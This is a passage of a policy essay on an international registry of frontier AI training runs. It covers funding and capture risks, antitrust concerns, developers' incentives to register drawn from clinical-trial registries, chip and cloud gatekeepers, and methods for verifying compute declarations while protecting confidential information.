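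This division suits a registry. Governments would pay for the committee that sets the threshold and the counting rules. Developers' fees could pay for the database and the software that compares filings. Auditing doubtful entries is closer to evaluation, and an auditor funded by developers' fees might hesitate to open an expensive case against the largest of them. Governments should therefore pay for audits too, or at least set the audit budget before anyone knows which companies the auditors will examine.

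### The antitrust objection

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a standards body brings competitors together. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to coordinate a slower pace of development and said that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Four days later Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. In his view, established companies could use the regulation to keep newcomers out and the exemption to stop competing with one another.

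Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*), and he didn't name Anthropic. A month earlier he had called competition between developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026), so he evidently thought there was competition to lose. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about incumbents writing the rules. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

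The companies may not need an antitrust waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for one for the three companies' safety talks, and several antitrust experts told The Indian Express that existing doctrine allows rivals to share information about cybersecurity. An agreement to train fewer or smaller models is riskier because it directly restricts output. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

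The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this could be the most important sentence in the document if it works as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. The commitment might well discourage the federal government from suing. But a president can't suspend the antitrust statutes by publishing an accord, and private plaintiffs can sue without the government's consent.

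FINRA's members have more protection from antitrust suits because a public authority supervises their rules. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that investors couldn't use antitrust law to challenge the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power over those commissions. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the companies reportedly plan it, would have no public supervisor and so no obvious claim to the same protection.

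A registry avoids the worst of this objection because recording training runs doesn't restrict anyone's output. It would still collect information that competitors shouldn't exchange. If five developers had seats on the operator's board and could read the entries, each would learn how large its rivals' runs were and when they were due to finish. One might bring its own release forward, or all five might choose to slow down. Company representatives could advise on the design of the form, but they should see only their own company's entries.

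Fees can also keep newcomers out. If the threshold were much lower, a flat fee of $200,000 could add a tenth to the cost of a start-up's $2 million run. The operator could avoid this by charging in proportion to compute, but the largest companies would then pay an even greater share of its budget.

### Five companies and one budget

Suppose a registry funds its $8 million budget by charging $200,000 for each of 40 entries a year, as in the earlier example of fee collection, and five large developers file 32 of the 40.

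| Registrant | Runs filed | Fees | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12 | $2.4 million | 30% |
| Company B | 8 | $1.6 million | 20% |
| Company C | 5 | $1.0 million | 12.5% |
| Company D | 4 | $0.8 million | 10% |
| Company E | 3 | $0.6 million | 7.5% |
| Eight smaller developers | 8 | $1.6 million | 20% |

If each member of staff costs $250,000 a year, Company A pays for nearly ten people. An operator that annoyed Company A would risk losing almost a third of its staff, and its director would know this even if A never made a threat. If A stopped filing and the overseers kept the budget the same, the other 28 entries would have to bring in $8 million. The fee would rise to about $286,000, so the other developers would also have a reason to want A kept happy.

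A reserve gives the operator time to resist. The number of months it can last without cutting its spending is

months = reserve / (annual budget × share withheld / 12)

With a reserve of $4 million, the operator could run for 20 months without Company A's fees, but for only seven and a half months without fees from all five companies. Twenty months is probably long enough to finish an audit and sue for the unpaid fees. If all five companies withheld their fees together, the operator would need help from governments within a year.

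The founders could also limit any one company's fees to 10 per cent of the budget. Companies A, B, C and D would then pay $800,000 each, and fees from all registrants would total $5.4 million. Twelve participating governments could cover the remaining $2.6 million at about $217,000 each. If Company A stopped paying, the same reserve would last five years. Under the limit, taxpayers would subsidise the largest developers. The sums are small, but the subsidy is hard to justify to a small company paying the full rate for its single run.

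Governments could also pay the whole cost. Split among the twelve, $8 million a year would be about $667,000 each. Hassabis expects industry to pay for most of his standards body because large-scale tests need so much computing. The case for industry funding is weaker for a registry, which needs a database, some engineers and a few auditors.

A compulsory levy would make it hard for companies to withhold money, and New York already makes large developers pay a share of its AI office's costs. But if companies A to D were American and the US government collected their fees for the registry, that government would control $5.8 million, or 72.5 per cent of the budget. It could withhold the money, as it withheld its dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency, so the registry would depend on one state instead of four companies. Developers should therefore pay the operator directly, with each government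 responsible only for enforcing the bills that its own companies leave unpaid.

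## Why developers would register

A developer that won't pay a registry's fees may not want to file at all. The operator can't search the developer's offices or arrest its directors, so others have to give developers reasons to file. Governments can make registration a legal duty and penalize companies that ignore it. They can also reserve benefits for registrants, such as using one filing in several countries. Journalists and researchers can embarrass companies missing from the list. Chip sellers, cloud providers and other third-party gatekeepers can refuse to serve unregistered developers, much as European investment firms turn away clients without a legal entity identifier.

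### When filing pays

A developer that cares only about money will register when

c < pF + gV

where c is the cost of registering, p the chance that the authorities detect an unregistered run, F the penalty, g the chance that a gatekeeper refuses to serve an unregistered developer, and V the value of the run. A benefit reserved for registrants lowers c, and damage to the company's reputation adds to F.

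Imagine a run that the developer expects to earn it $2 billion. Registering costs $200,000 in fees and perhaps $300,000 in staff time. There is also a 5 per cent chance that a rival obtains the confidential entry and takes a $40 million contract, which adds an expected loss of $2 million. The total cost is $2.5 million. If the authorities detect half of all unregistered runs, the developer's choice depends on the penalty and the gatekeepers as follows:

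| What an unregistered developer faces | pF | gV | Total | Does it register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed fine of $1 million | $0.5 million | 0 | $0.5 million | No |
| A fine of 1 per cent of its $20 billion turnover | $100 million | 0 | $100 million | Yes |
| The $1 million fine and a 10 per cent chance of losing the run | $0.5 million | $200 million | $200.5 million | Yes |
| The $1 million fine and a 10 per cent chance of a delay that costs $100 million | $0.5 million | $10 million | $10.5 million | Yes |

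New York can seek a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation of most reporting duties in its AI law. Even if detection were certain, that fine would be less than half the cost of registering and a two-thousandth of the value of the run. The last row replaces V with the cost of a delay, because a developer turned away by one cloud provider may find another a month later.

Fixed amounts matter even less as runs become more valuable. The cost of a leak probably grows with the run, so c can be written as k + qsV, where k is the fees and staff time, q the chance of a leak and s the share of the run's value that a leak would destroy. Dividing the whole condition by V gives

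k/V + qs < pF/V + g

For a very valuable run, k/V and pF/V are close to zero, so the developer files if, roughly, qs < g. In the example, a leak has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would destroy 2 per cent of the run's value, so the developer would file if the chance of refusal exceeded 0.1 per cent. If a leak would destroy half the value, the chance of refusal would have to exceed 2.5 per cent.

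Developers need a much stronger incentive to register if the register enforces a ban on large runs. A developer that registers a forbidden run loses all of V, so it will register only if pF is greater than (1 − g)V. Even if gatekeepers stopped 90% of unregistered runs and the authorities detected half of them, the fine for this $2 billion run would have to exceed $400 million.

### Medical journals demand registration

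Clinical-trial registries offer the best evidence on whether gatekeepers can get people to register. Researchers enter a trial in a public database before it begins, so they can't quietly drop it if the drug fails. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its members' journals would refuse to publish unregistered trials. From July 2005, researchers had to register new trials before enrolling patients. For trials already under way, the deadline was 13 September 2005. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, the editors required that the registry be owned by a nonprofit and free for the public to access, and at first only ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine, qualified.

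*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the registry's records before and after the September deadline. The number of trials rose 73 per cent, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. The number of organisations supplying records almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969. Universities, foundations and similar bodies had registered 273 trials of treatments by May and 4,825 by October.

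American law already required companies to register some trials of experimental drugs for serious diseases. Companies' registrations of trials outside that law rose from 77 to 1,348, so the editors' rule reached research beyond the legal requirement.

The study has no control group, and scandals over the safety of the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil had also increased public pressure for openness. But registrations peaked in the weeks around the journals' deadline, which public pressure doesn't explain. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that registrations in a Japanese registry peaked in the same month.

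Registrations in Japan then fell below 40 a month for about two and a half years. Part of the peak was presumably a backlog of trials already under way, so the 73 per cent increase in the American registry probably overstates the lasting effect. Registrations in Japan were still low a year after a health research grant programme began requiring registration in April 2007. A benefit reserved for registrants may attract few registrations if most potential registrants don't need it.

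Journal editors also evidently published some papers that their own registration rule, or one like it, should have excluded. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study that found no registration for 28 per cent of trials in ten leading journals. Another study found none for 39 per cent of a wider sample of published trials.

#### Empty boxes

Some companies registered their trials but revealed very little. In May 2005, the pharmaceutical company Merck used a term like "investigational drug" instead of naming the treatment in 91 per cent of its records. The ICMJE (2005) warned that editors would treat missing or uninformative fields as inadequate registration, and by October the figure for Merck had fallen below 1 per cent. Companies could still leave a trial's main outcome blank, and did so for 24 per cent of the trials they added between May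 and October. Pfizer filled it in for 99 per cent of its new records and Novartis for 3 per cent.

A chip seller that checked only whether a developer had a run number would encourage entries of the same quality. The provisional numbers suggested earlier should therefore be recognisable as provisional and expire after 30 days if the developer hasn't supplied the compute figure.

The journals' success shows that private gatekeepers can change behaviour within months when they control something registrants need. Developers need chips at least as much as researchers need publications. But developers have more to lose from disclosure, because a researcher who wants to publish a trial will reveal it anyway, while a developer may want to keep a run secret permanently. *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008) recalls that even drug companies initially resisted registration as a burden that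 would stifle competition.

### A large fine that nobody collects

Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will report its results. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. People disputed which trials the law covered until a clarifying rule took effect in January 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

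DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry in September 2019 and used the legal criteria to find every trial whose results were due. Of these 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9 per cent) had reported on time, and 63.8 per cent had reported either on time or late. The share reporting on time stopped improving in July 2018.

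At the 2019 rate of $12,103 a day, a sponsor that reported a year late risked a fine of $4.4 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion, but they found no record of any fines. Anyone could look up an overdue trial, so violations were easy to detect. The condition can therefore predict what a developer will do only if p is the chance that the authorities both detect a violation and punish it.

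That chance has remained tiny. By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. It sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The agency has still not imposed a fine, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the publication of trial results.

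In March 2026 the FDA wrote to the sponsors of more than 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing results. Eight formal notices for 3,000 overdue trials would be a rate of about 0.27 per cent. If an AI regulator punished unregistered runs at that rate, the expected cost of even the $200 million turnover fine in the table would be only about $530,000, and the developer would not register.

The 2020 study can't prove that fines would have worked, because it has no comparison group of sponsors that faced them. Companies were more likely than universities to report on time, although neither group had been fined. Larger sponsors also reported on time more often, perhaps because they had staff to handle the paperwork. Frontier developers resemble large companies more than small university departments, which is a reason to expect them to comply better.

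According to TranspariMED, the FDA has difficulty partly because it must study each trial's file to establish whether the law applies. The agency estimates that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to be covered have no results, while an independent tracker's figure is 21.5 per cent. A compute threshold would spare an AI regulator most of this work, except for runs close to the threshold.

#### Reputation without penalties

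DeVito and colleagues set up a public website that names each sponsor with overdue results. The FDA later agreed to publish its preliminary notices but rejected a petition asking it to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In the 2020 study, 36.2 per cent of due trials lacked results, a higher share than in either recent estimate. The counts use different methods, but reporting seems to have improved without fines. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, says that simple reminders from regulators in Europe have also worked well.

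Reputation has had much less effect where no law applies. In October 2020, ClinicalTrials.gov was missing results for 1,468 trials sponsored by thirty British universities, about nine in ten of those due under World Health Organization guidance. The American reporting law covered only four of the 1,468, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Results from some of the other trials may have appeared in journals, but the universities plainly didn't fear criticism for leaving them out of the registry.

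Outsiders can criticise a sponsor because they can see that its results are late. A registry could make similar criticism of developers possible by publishing which closing entries are overdue, since the sample entry already makes the status and run number public. But outsiders couldn't criticise a developer that never filed an opening entry, because they wouldn't know about the run.

Closing entries will probably be harder to obtain than opening ones. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64 per cent of them in advance but posted results in the registry for only 46 per cent. The law did not require results from every trial, so the gap doesn't measure noncompliance. But researchers who have already published have little reason to return to the registry. Similarly,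 a developer that has finished training no longer needs the chips for that run. Gatekeepers could refuse to supply chips for its next run until it files the overdue entry.

### Who could refuse an AI developer

| Gatekeeper | What it would check | When it could refuse | Which developers it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Whether the buyer is up to date with its filings | Before delivery | Those that already have enough chips or make their own |
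| Cloud provider | The number of the planned run | Before training starts | Those with their own data centres |
| Business customer | The number of the run behind a model | Before using the model | Those that keep their models for internal use |

Chip sellers have the strongest position because there are few of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item. But sellers deliver chips months or years before a developer plans a particular run on them, so they can check the buyer's past filings but not the run's number. A cloud provider can ask for the number each time a customer reserves a large cluster.

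Customers act last, too late to prevent the training run, but they can put pressure on a developer that trained a model out of reach of the other two. McKernon and colleagues would rely on this pressure more than on fines. A bank that had to check the register before buying an AI service would not need to understand how the developer trained the model. A developer that had not registered the model would lose the business of the bank and every other company under the same duty.

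Gatekeepers also have reasons not to check registration. If each of the 60,000 chips in the sample entry cost $30,000, the seller would risk a $1.8 billion order by asking for proof. A medical journal can replace a rejected paper with another, but a chip seller would worry about losing the order to a competitor that didn't ask. Governments would therefore have to require all sellers to ask at once and punish those that didn't. If the threat of punishment were credible, the seller would seldom lose the order, because filing would burden the developer far less than going without chips.

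Some gatekeepers would have to police themselves. Belfield suggests that a registry of advanced chips could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and the last four also train AI models. Google's cloud division can demand a run number from an outside customer, but it's unlikely to cut off Google DeepMind. The government or the companies that make the chips have to impose the duty on these four.

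### Belfield's chip agreement

Belfield would apply the pressure to whole countries. His proposal has three connected parts:

- Each state would regulate its own frontier developers and could let them accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they complied.
- An International AI Agency would develop common standards and certify that states' regulation met them.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, member states would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any state without a certified regime.

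The idea follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that don't accept the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state that lost access to chips could regain it by bringing its regulation up to standard. The idea also resembles the certification of states that Trager and colleagues proposed, but it relies on restricting one scarce product instead of banning trade in AI goods more widely.

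If the standards included a national register of training runs, a government that wanted chips for its companies would have to set one up. A single developer could still leave out a run. The agreement would deny chips to the developer's country only if the agency found that the government tolerated such omissions, so the government would also need to punish the developer or restrict its purchases.

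The scheme could begin with few members, since the main companies in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield would introduce it in stages. Member states would first give each advanced chip a unique number and record its owners, then audit the chain of sellers. Later chips might contain hardware that stopped them from working unless an outside party regularly renewed its approval, so access could be controlled even after a chip was sold. Importing countries would need to trust whoever controlled the approval, who could also shut down lawful projects.

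Advanced chips are difficult to stockpile because better ones soon replace them. A country with a large store could train models for a while after losing access to new chips, but it would fall behind. It could also try to smuggle chips, which Belfield accepts will happen on some scale. With 6,000 smuggled chips, a tenth of the number in the sample entry, it would need more than two and a half years to complete the same run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 48 days, so the scheme would enforce a high threshold much better than a low one.

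He also acknowledges that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent a system that let others decide whether they could buy chips. China might see it as another hostile measure, although he argues that it would at least offer a way out of the existing export controls. He thinks the international agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. Such an agency could enforce registration among its members and their customers, but it could not provide the shared record that the United States and China would both need.

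Like the import bans that Trager and colleagues proposed, the scheme is weakest against the United States. Taiwan depends on American support for its security, so it would be very unlikely to stop making chips for American companies over an incomplete register.

### Developers beyond the gates

A company that owns its data centres can train on the chips it already has without a cloud provider's permission, and losing access to the next generation may seem a distant threat. If its sales don't depend on registration either, g is close to zero and its decision depends on pF. At a registration cost of $2.5 million, the turnover fine of $200 million would be enough if the company thought it had more than a 1.25 per cent chance of paying it. The regulator would have to be able to find the run independently, by the methods in the next section, and be willing to collect the fine.

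A developer that designs its own chips may still have to register. Google designs its own AI processors but relies on outside manufacturers such as TSMC, which could demand proof of registration if Taiwanese law required it. A country that can also manufacture the chips would avoid this control entirely. Belfield judged in September 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from an independent supply chain. Export restrictions give China a strong reason to build one sooner, so a registry that relied only on chips would gradually lose leverage over one of the two countries it most needs.

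Fines and supplier restrictions are less likely to work on state projects, because a government is unlikely to fine its own defence laboratory and can order domestic suppliers to serve it. Among the clinical trials that DeVito and colleagues examined, those sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with only 31.4 per cent reporting results on time. There were only 194 of these trials, and reporting medical results late is very different from keeping military secrets, but a legal duty evidently doesn't ensure that a government will obey its own rules. Chip exporters could still put pressure on a smaller state that imported its hardware. The United States and China would register state runs only if each expected the other to do the same and valued information about the other's runs more than its own secrecy.

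Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier runs together in a public-private partnership. If they did, the governments enforcing registration would also be the main registrants. They could easily register a joint project with one another, but no gatekeeper could make them disclose it to outsiders.

Developers of openly released models also need chips, so chip sellers and cloud providers can demand registration before training. After release, anyone can copy the parameters and run the model on their own computers. A developer that charges nothing loses no sales when a bank refuses to use an unregistered model, although it may lose the influence it hoped to gain. Websites that host models could refuse to host an unregistered one, but users could still share copies with each other. A company that wanted to use the model might offer to register the training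 run on the developer's behalf, but it wouldn't know which chips the developer had used or when the run took place.

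## Checking entries and protecting confidential information

A fine for a missing or false entry deters a developer only if someone can detect the violation. This is the purpose of verification, in which someone other than the registrant checks whether each entry is true, whether the list is complete and, if a rule applied to a run, whether the run obeyed it.

In the sample entry, the developer reports 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP on 60,000 chips. An inspector can compare this with the developer's logs, the cloud provider's records and the chips in the building. Checking that the registry is complete is hardest, because an unreported run leaves the inspector with no entry to compare and perhaps no building to visit. The evidence needed to check compliance depends on the rule. An accurate entry would show whether a run stayed under a treaty cap of 10^27 FLOP, but if the treaty banned certain training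 data, someone would have to examine the data.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work in much the same way, but they split completeness into accounting for all the work done in known data centres and making sure there are no unknown ones. Their RAND working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would notice 95 per cent of false entries but only 30 per cent of undeclared runs, better checks on the entries would do little to improve the register as a whole.

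### Is the entry true?

Inspectors can start by counting the chips at the declared site. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chip counts and a requirement that developers keep detailed records of their training runs would each take less than a year to introduce. A chip count shows that the developer could have carried out the run it declared, but not that it did.

A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used in between. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, start from the saved parameters and see whether the same training produces nearly the same result. If 5 per cent of the intervals have false records, the chance that a sample of n intervals includes at least one of them is about

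P = 1 − 0.95^n

For n = 60, this is 95 per cent. If the developer divided the sample run into 10,000 intervals of about 14 minutes, 60 of them would make up 0.6 per cent of the run, and 1,000 chips of the same type could repeat them in about five weeks. With 100,000 shorter intervals, 60 checks would take less than four days, but the developer would have to save ten times as many copies of the model.

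Neither the inspectors nor the developer would want to re-run part of the training on the other's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster". The inspectors would supply the chips and guard them against tampering, while the developer would control everything that left the room. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and expect partial re-running to need one to five years of development.

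### Is the list complete?

In a known data centre, inspectors can calculate how much computing nobody has explained:

unexplained compute = capacity of the chips − confirmed uses

Over 90 days, the 60,000 chips in the sample entry could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors confirmed jobs totalling 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 3 × 10^25 would be unaccounted for. That is too little for a run above 10^26 FLOP but enough for one above the European threshold of 10^25. Inspectors would also have to add the unaccounted-for computation from the company's other data centres and from earlier months.

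Some of the remainder will have an innocent explanation. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer honestly describes as 10^25 FLOP might take 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. The closing entry could list these repeated calculations separately, just as it lists work repeated after failures.

Inspectors would have less to account for if some chips clearly couldn't be used in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but the slow connections would make them nearly useless for training a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. Existing equipment would be enough, though the limits might need to change as training methods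 do.

Unknown data centres are harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are not monitored. They expect the third task to fail first as compute thresholds fall. Facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts, are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but confidence drops sharply below that size. A site with 60,000 such chips would be well above it. The 10,000-chip estimate rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

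Records of chip sales could help the registry estimate what is missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its separate catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 per cent of the chips. Public information is therefore far from complete, but this isn't evidence of secret training, since many of the other 4.5 million chips belong to smaller firms that Epoch AI didn't identify individually.

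Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips rather than searching for data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, governments would have to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement began.

Employees are another source of information. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest that staff could privately read what their employer had declared about their work and tell inspectors if it was wrong. Whistleblowers could also reveal undeclared runs. This would need little new technology, but nobody knows how many employees would come forward, and developers may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

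### Did the run obey the rules?

A registry that only records training runs can leave the testing of finished models to others, but a treaty that limited dangerous capabilities would need those tests. Inspectors would also have to be sure that the model they tested was the one the developer had registered.

Some chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can read in full. The developer supplies the model, the inspectors supply the test questions, and the program releases only the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Scher and Thiergart consider the method nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough for rival states to rely on. They add that the science of testing models is immature,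 so even a perfectly secure test might measure the wrong thing.

### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues do not examine which organisations should carry out the checks, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to later research. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from what each check requires.

| Check | What it observes | What it needs | How ready it is | Who could operate it |
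|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The number and identity of chips at a declared site | Access, serial numbers, cameras | Less than a year (Scher and Thiergart) | National or international inspectors |
| Partial re-running | Whether declared training gives the declared result | Saved records and a trusted cluster | One to five years (Scher and Thiergart) | Inspectors and the developer together |
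| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signs of activity | Sensors near the chips, and trusted computers to analyse the readings | Technical problems remain unsolved (Baker and colleagues) | Inspectors, with devices both sides have examined |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices on the connections, and new hardware for the strongest versions | Needs substantial engineering (Baker and colleagues) | Inspectors, with devices both sides have examined |
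| Security features inside chips | The programs and data that the chips process | Secure chips, perhaps in place of existing ones | Current features are probably not robust (Baker and colleagues) | Chip makers build them and inspectors read the results |
| A separate recording processor | The work of the chip beside it | A processor and sealed case for each chip or server | Two to five years (Scher and Thiergart) | An international standards body |
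| Chip register | The owner and location of each chip | Reports from sellers and owners | Less than a year (Scher and Thiergart) | A central regulator |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | What employees know | Protected contact with inspectors | Mostly ready, with unclear effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) | Inspectors, with the companies' consent |
| National intelligence | Signs of undeclared sites and runs | Nothing at the site | In use elsewhere, with unclear effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) | Governments |

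Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support in their time estimates. They also observe that greater access can make up for immature technology, since an inspector who can read a developer's code doesn't need a sophisticated sensor. The checks that governments could introduce soonest therefore tend to be the most intrusive, while those that reveal the least to inspectors still need years of work.

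The separate recording processor is meant to avoid this choice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small, secure computer that sits beside an AI chip and produces claims about the chip's use that outsiders can verify. A sealed case protects the computer and the chip from tampering. A registrar could receive a signed statement that the chip had done a certain amount of work, without seeing the model.

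Rival governments would have to trust the processor's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would work only while both processors gave the same answer. They guess that this might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. For the sample run's $1.8 billion of chips, it would rise from $90 million to $180 million. An international body would set the standard, supervise the factories and keep a register of chip plants, chips and data centres.

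It would also test a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If 1,000 faulty devices left the factories, this test would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, so Aarne and Petrie combine it with several others. A registry does not need the power to switch chips off, which Belfield's proposal would build into similar hardware.

Building better security into the chips themselves could be much more expensive than using sensors and taps, which work with existing chips but give less precise readings. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

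### Who can see what

Every check on this list gives somebody information that a rival would like to have. In the sample entry, all participating governments can read most of the fields. Narrower tiers of access would protect developers better:

| Who | What they can see about run 2027-014 |
|---|---|
| The public | The developer, the run's status, "above 10^26 FLOP", and whether an entry is overdue |
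| Other participating governments | Approximate compute and dates, and whether the entry passed its checks |
| The developer's own registrar and the central operator | The full entry |
| Inspectors | The parts of the training record they have challenged, inside a secure room |
| Nobody, unless there is a challenge | The rest of the training record |

Inspections also need a limit on what information inspectors can take out of the room. Baker and colleagues describe options ranging from a single yes or no to unlimited intermediate results. Sixty yes-or-no answers, one for each repeated interval, contain 60 bits. The parameters in use in the sample model, stored at two bytes each, contain about 1.3 × 10^13 bits. A developer can therefore release the answers at little risk, provided nothing else leaves with them. Human inspectors often need more than a yes or no to decide what to examine next,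 so stricter secrecy makes it harder for them to adapt the inspection to what they find.

### Filing a fingerprint

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix its records now and show them later. For the sample run, it could work like this:

1. During training, the developer saves a record of each of the 10,000 intervals. It adds a long random number to each record so that nobody can identify the contents by trying out guesses.
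2. A program called a hash function turns each record into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters, whether the record is one word or several terabytes. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the record from the fingerprint or to find a second record that matches it.
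3. The software joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a new fingerprint for each pair. After 14 rounds, a single fingerprint represents all 10,000 records.
4. The developer files this fingerprint with the registrar, who adds the date. The records stay with the developer.
5. Inspectors then draw 60 interval numbers at random. They do this after the filing, so the developer couldn't have known which records they would choose.
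6. The developer loads those 60 records into the trusted cluster, with the 14 neighbouring fingerprints needed to connect each one to the fingerprint on file. If the calculation reproduces that fingerprint, the records are the ones the developer committed to.
7. The cluster repeats the 60 intervals and reports whether the results match.

The fingerprint proves that a record hasn't changed since the filing date, but the inspectors still have to repeat some of the training to check whether the record was true in the first place. The fingerprint also reveals nothing about runs for which the developer didn't file one.

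The developer could file one every week instead of waiting until the end, so that it could not rewrite early records in light of later events. The agreement would have to say how long the developer must keep the records and what happens if it can't produce one. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A registry could count a missing record as a failed check, with an exception for proven accidents.

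### How nuclear inspectors protect secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced similar objections for decades. It accounts for nuclear material much as inspectors would account for compute. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock. States report the figures, and IAEA inspectors measure the material to confirm them.

The standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, allows the agency to request only the minimum information it needs. The agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets and may not pass what it learns to other states, although its governing board can receive the information needed to apply the agreement. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the state's premises instead of taking copies. A state can reject a proposed inspector and have its own officials accompany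 those it accepts. An additional agreement that many states have joined since 1997 allows "managed access", in which a plant may shield sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still verify what they came to check.

A training-run registry could copy most of these rules. But repeating part of a training run to check an entry requires the developer's code, data and parameters, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to build a reactor. Chip counts and power readings are more like nuclear accounting, since they measure a quantity without revealing the method. They are less conclusive than repeating part of a run, so an agreement could use them for routine checks and repeat part of a run only when an entry is disputed.

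Confidentiality rules also depend on the people who apply them. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A government asked to admit foreign inspectors to an AI laboratory would remember such a case, and a promise of compensation for leaks would not fully reassure it.

The nuclear system also places its heaviest duties on states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they have offered. An AI registry would have to start with the states leading in AI, because they host the largest training runs.

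Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and argues that the comparison is still useful despite differences like these, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. One of those works, Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, found that more complex technologies required closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This suggests that rivals could agree on counting chips long before they agreed on a trusted cluster.

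### Should the registry send inspectors?

The founders could let the registry inspect data centres itself, or limit it to keeping records and leave inspection to national authorities or a separate international agency.

| | The registry inspects | National authorities inspect | A separate agency inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
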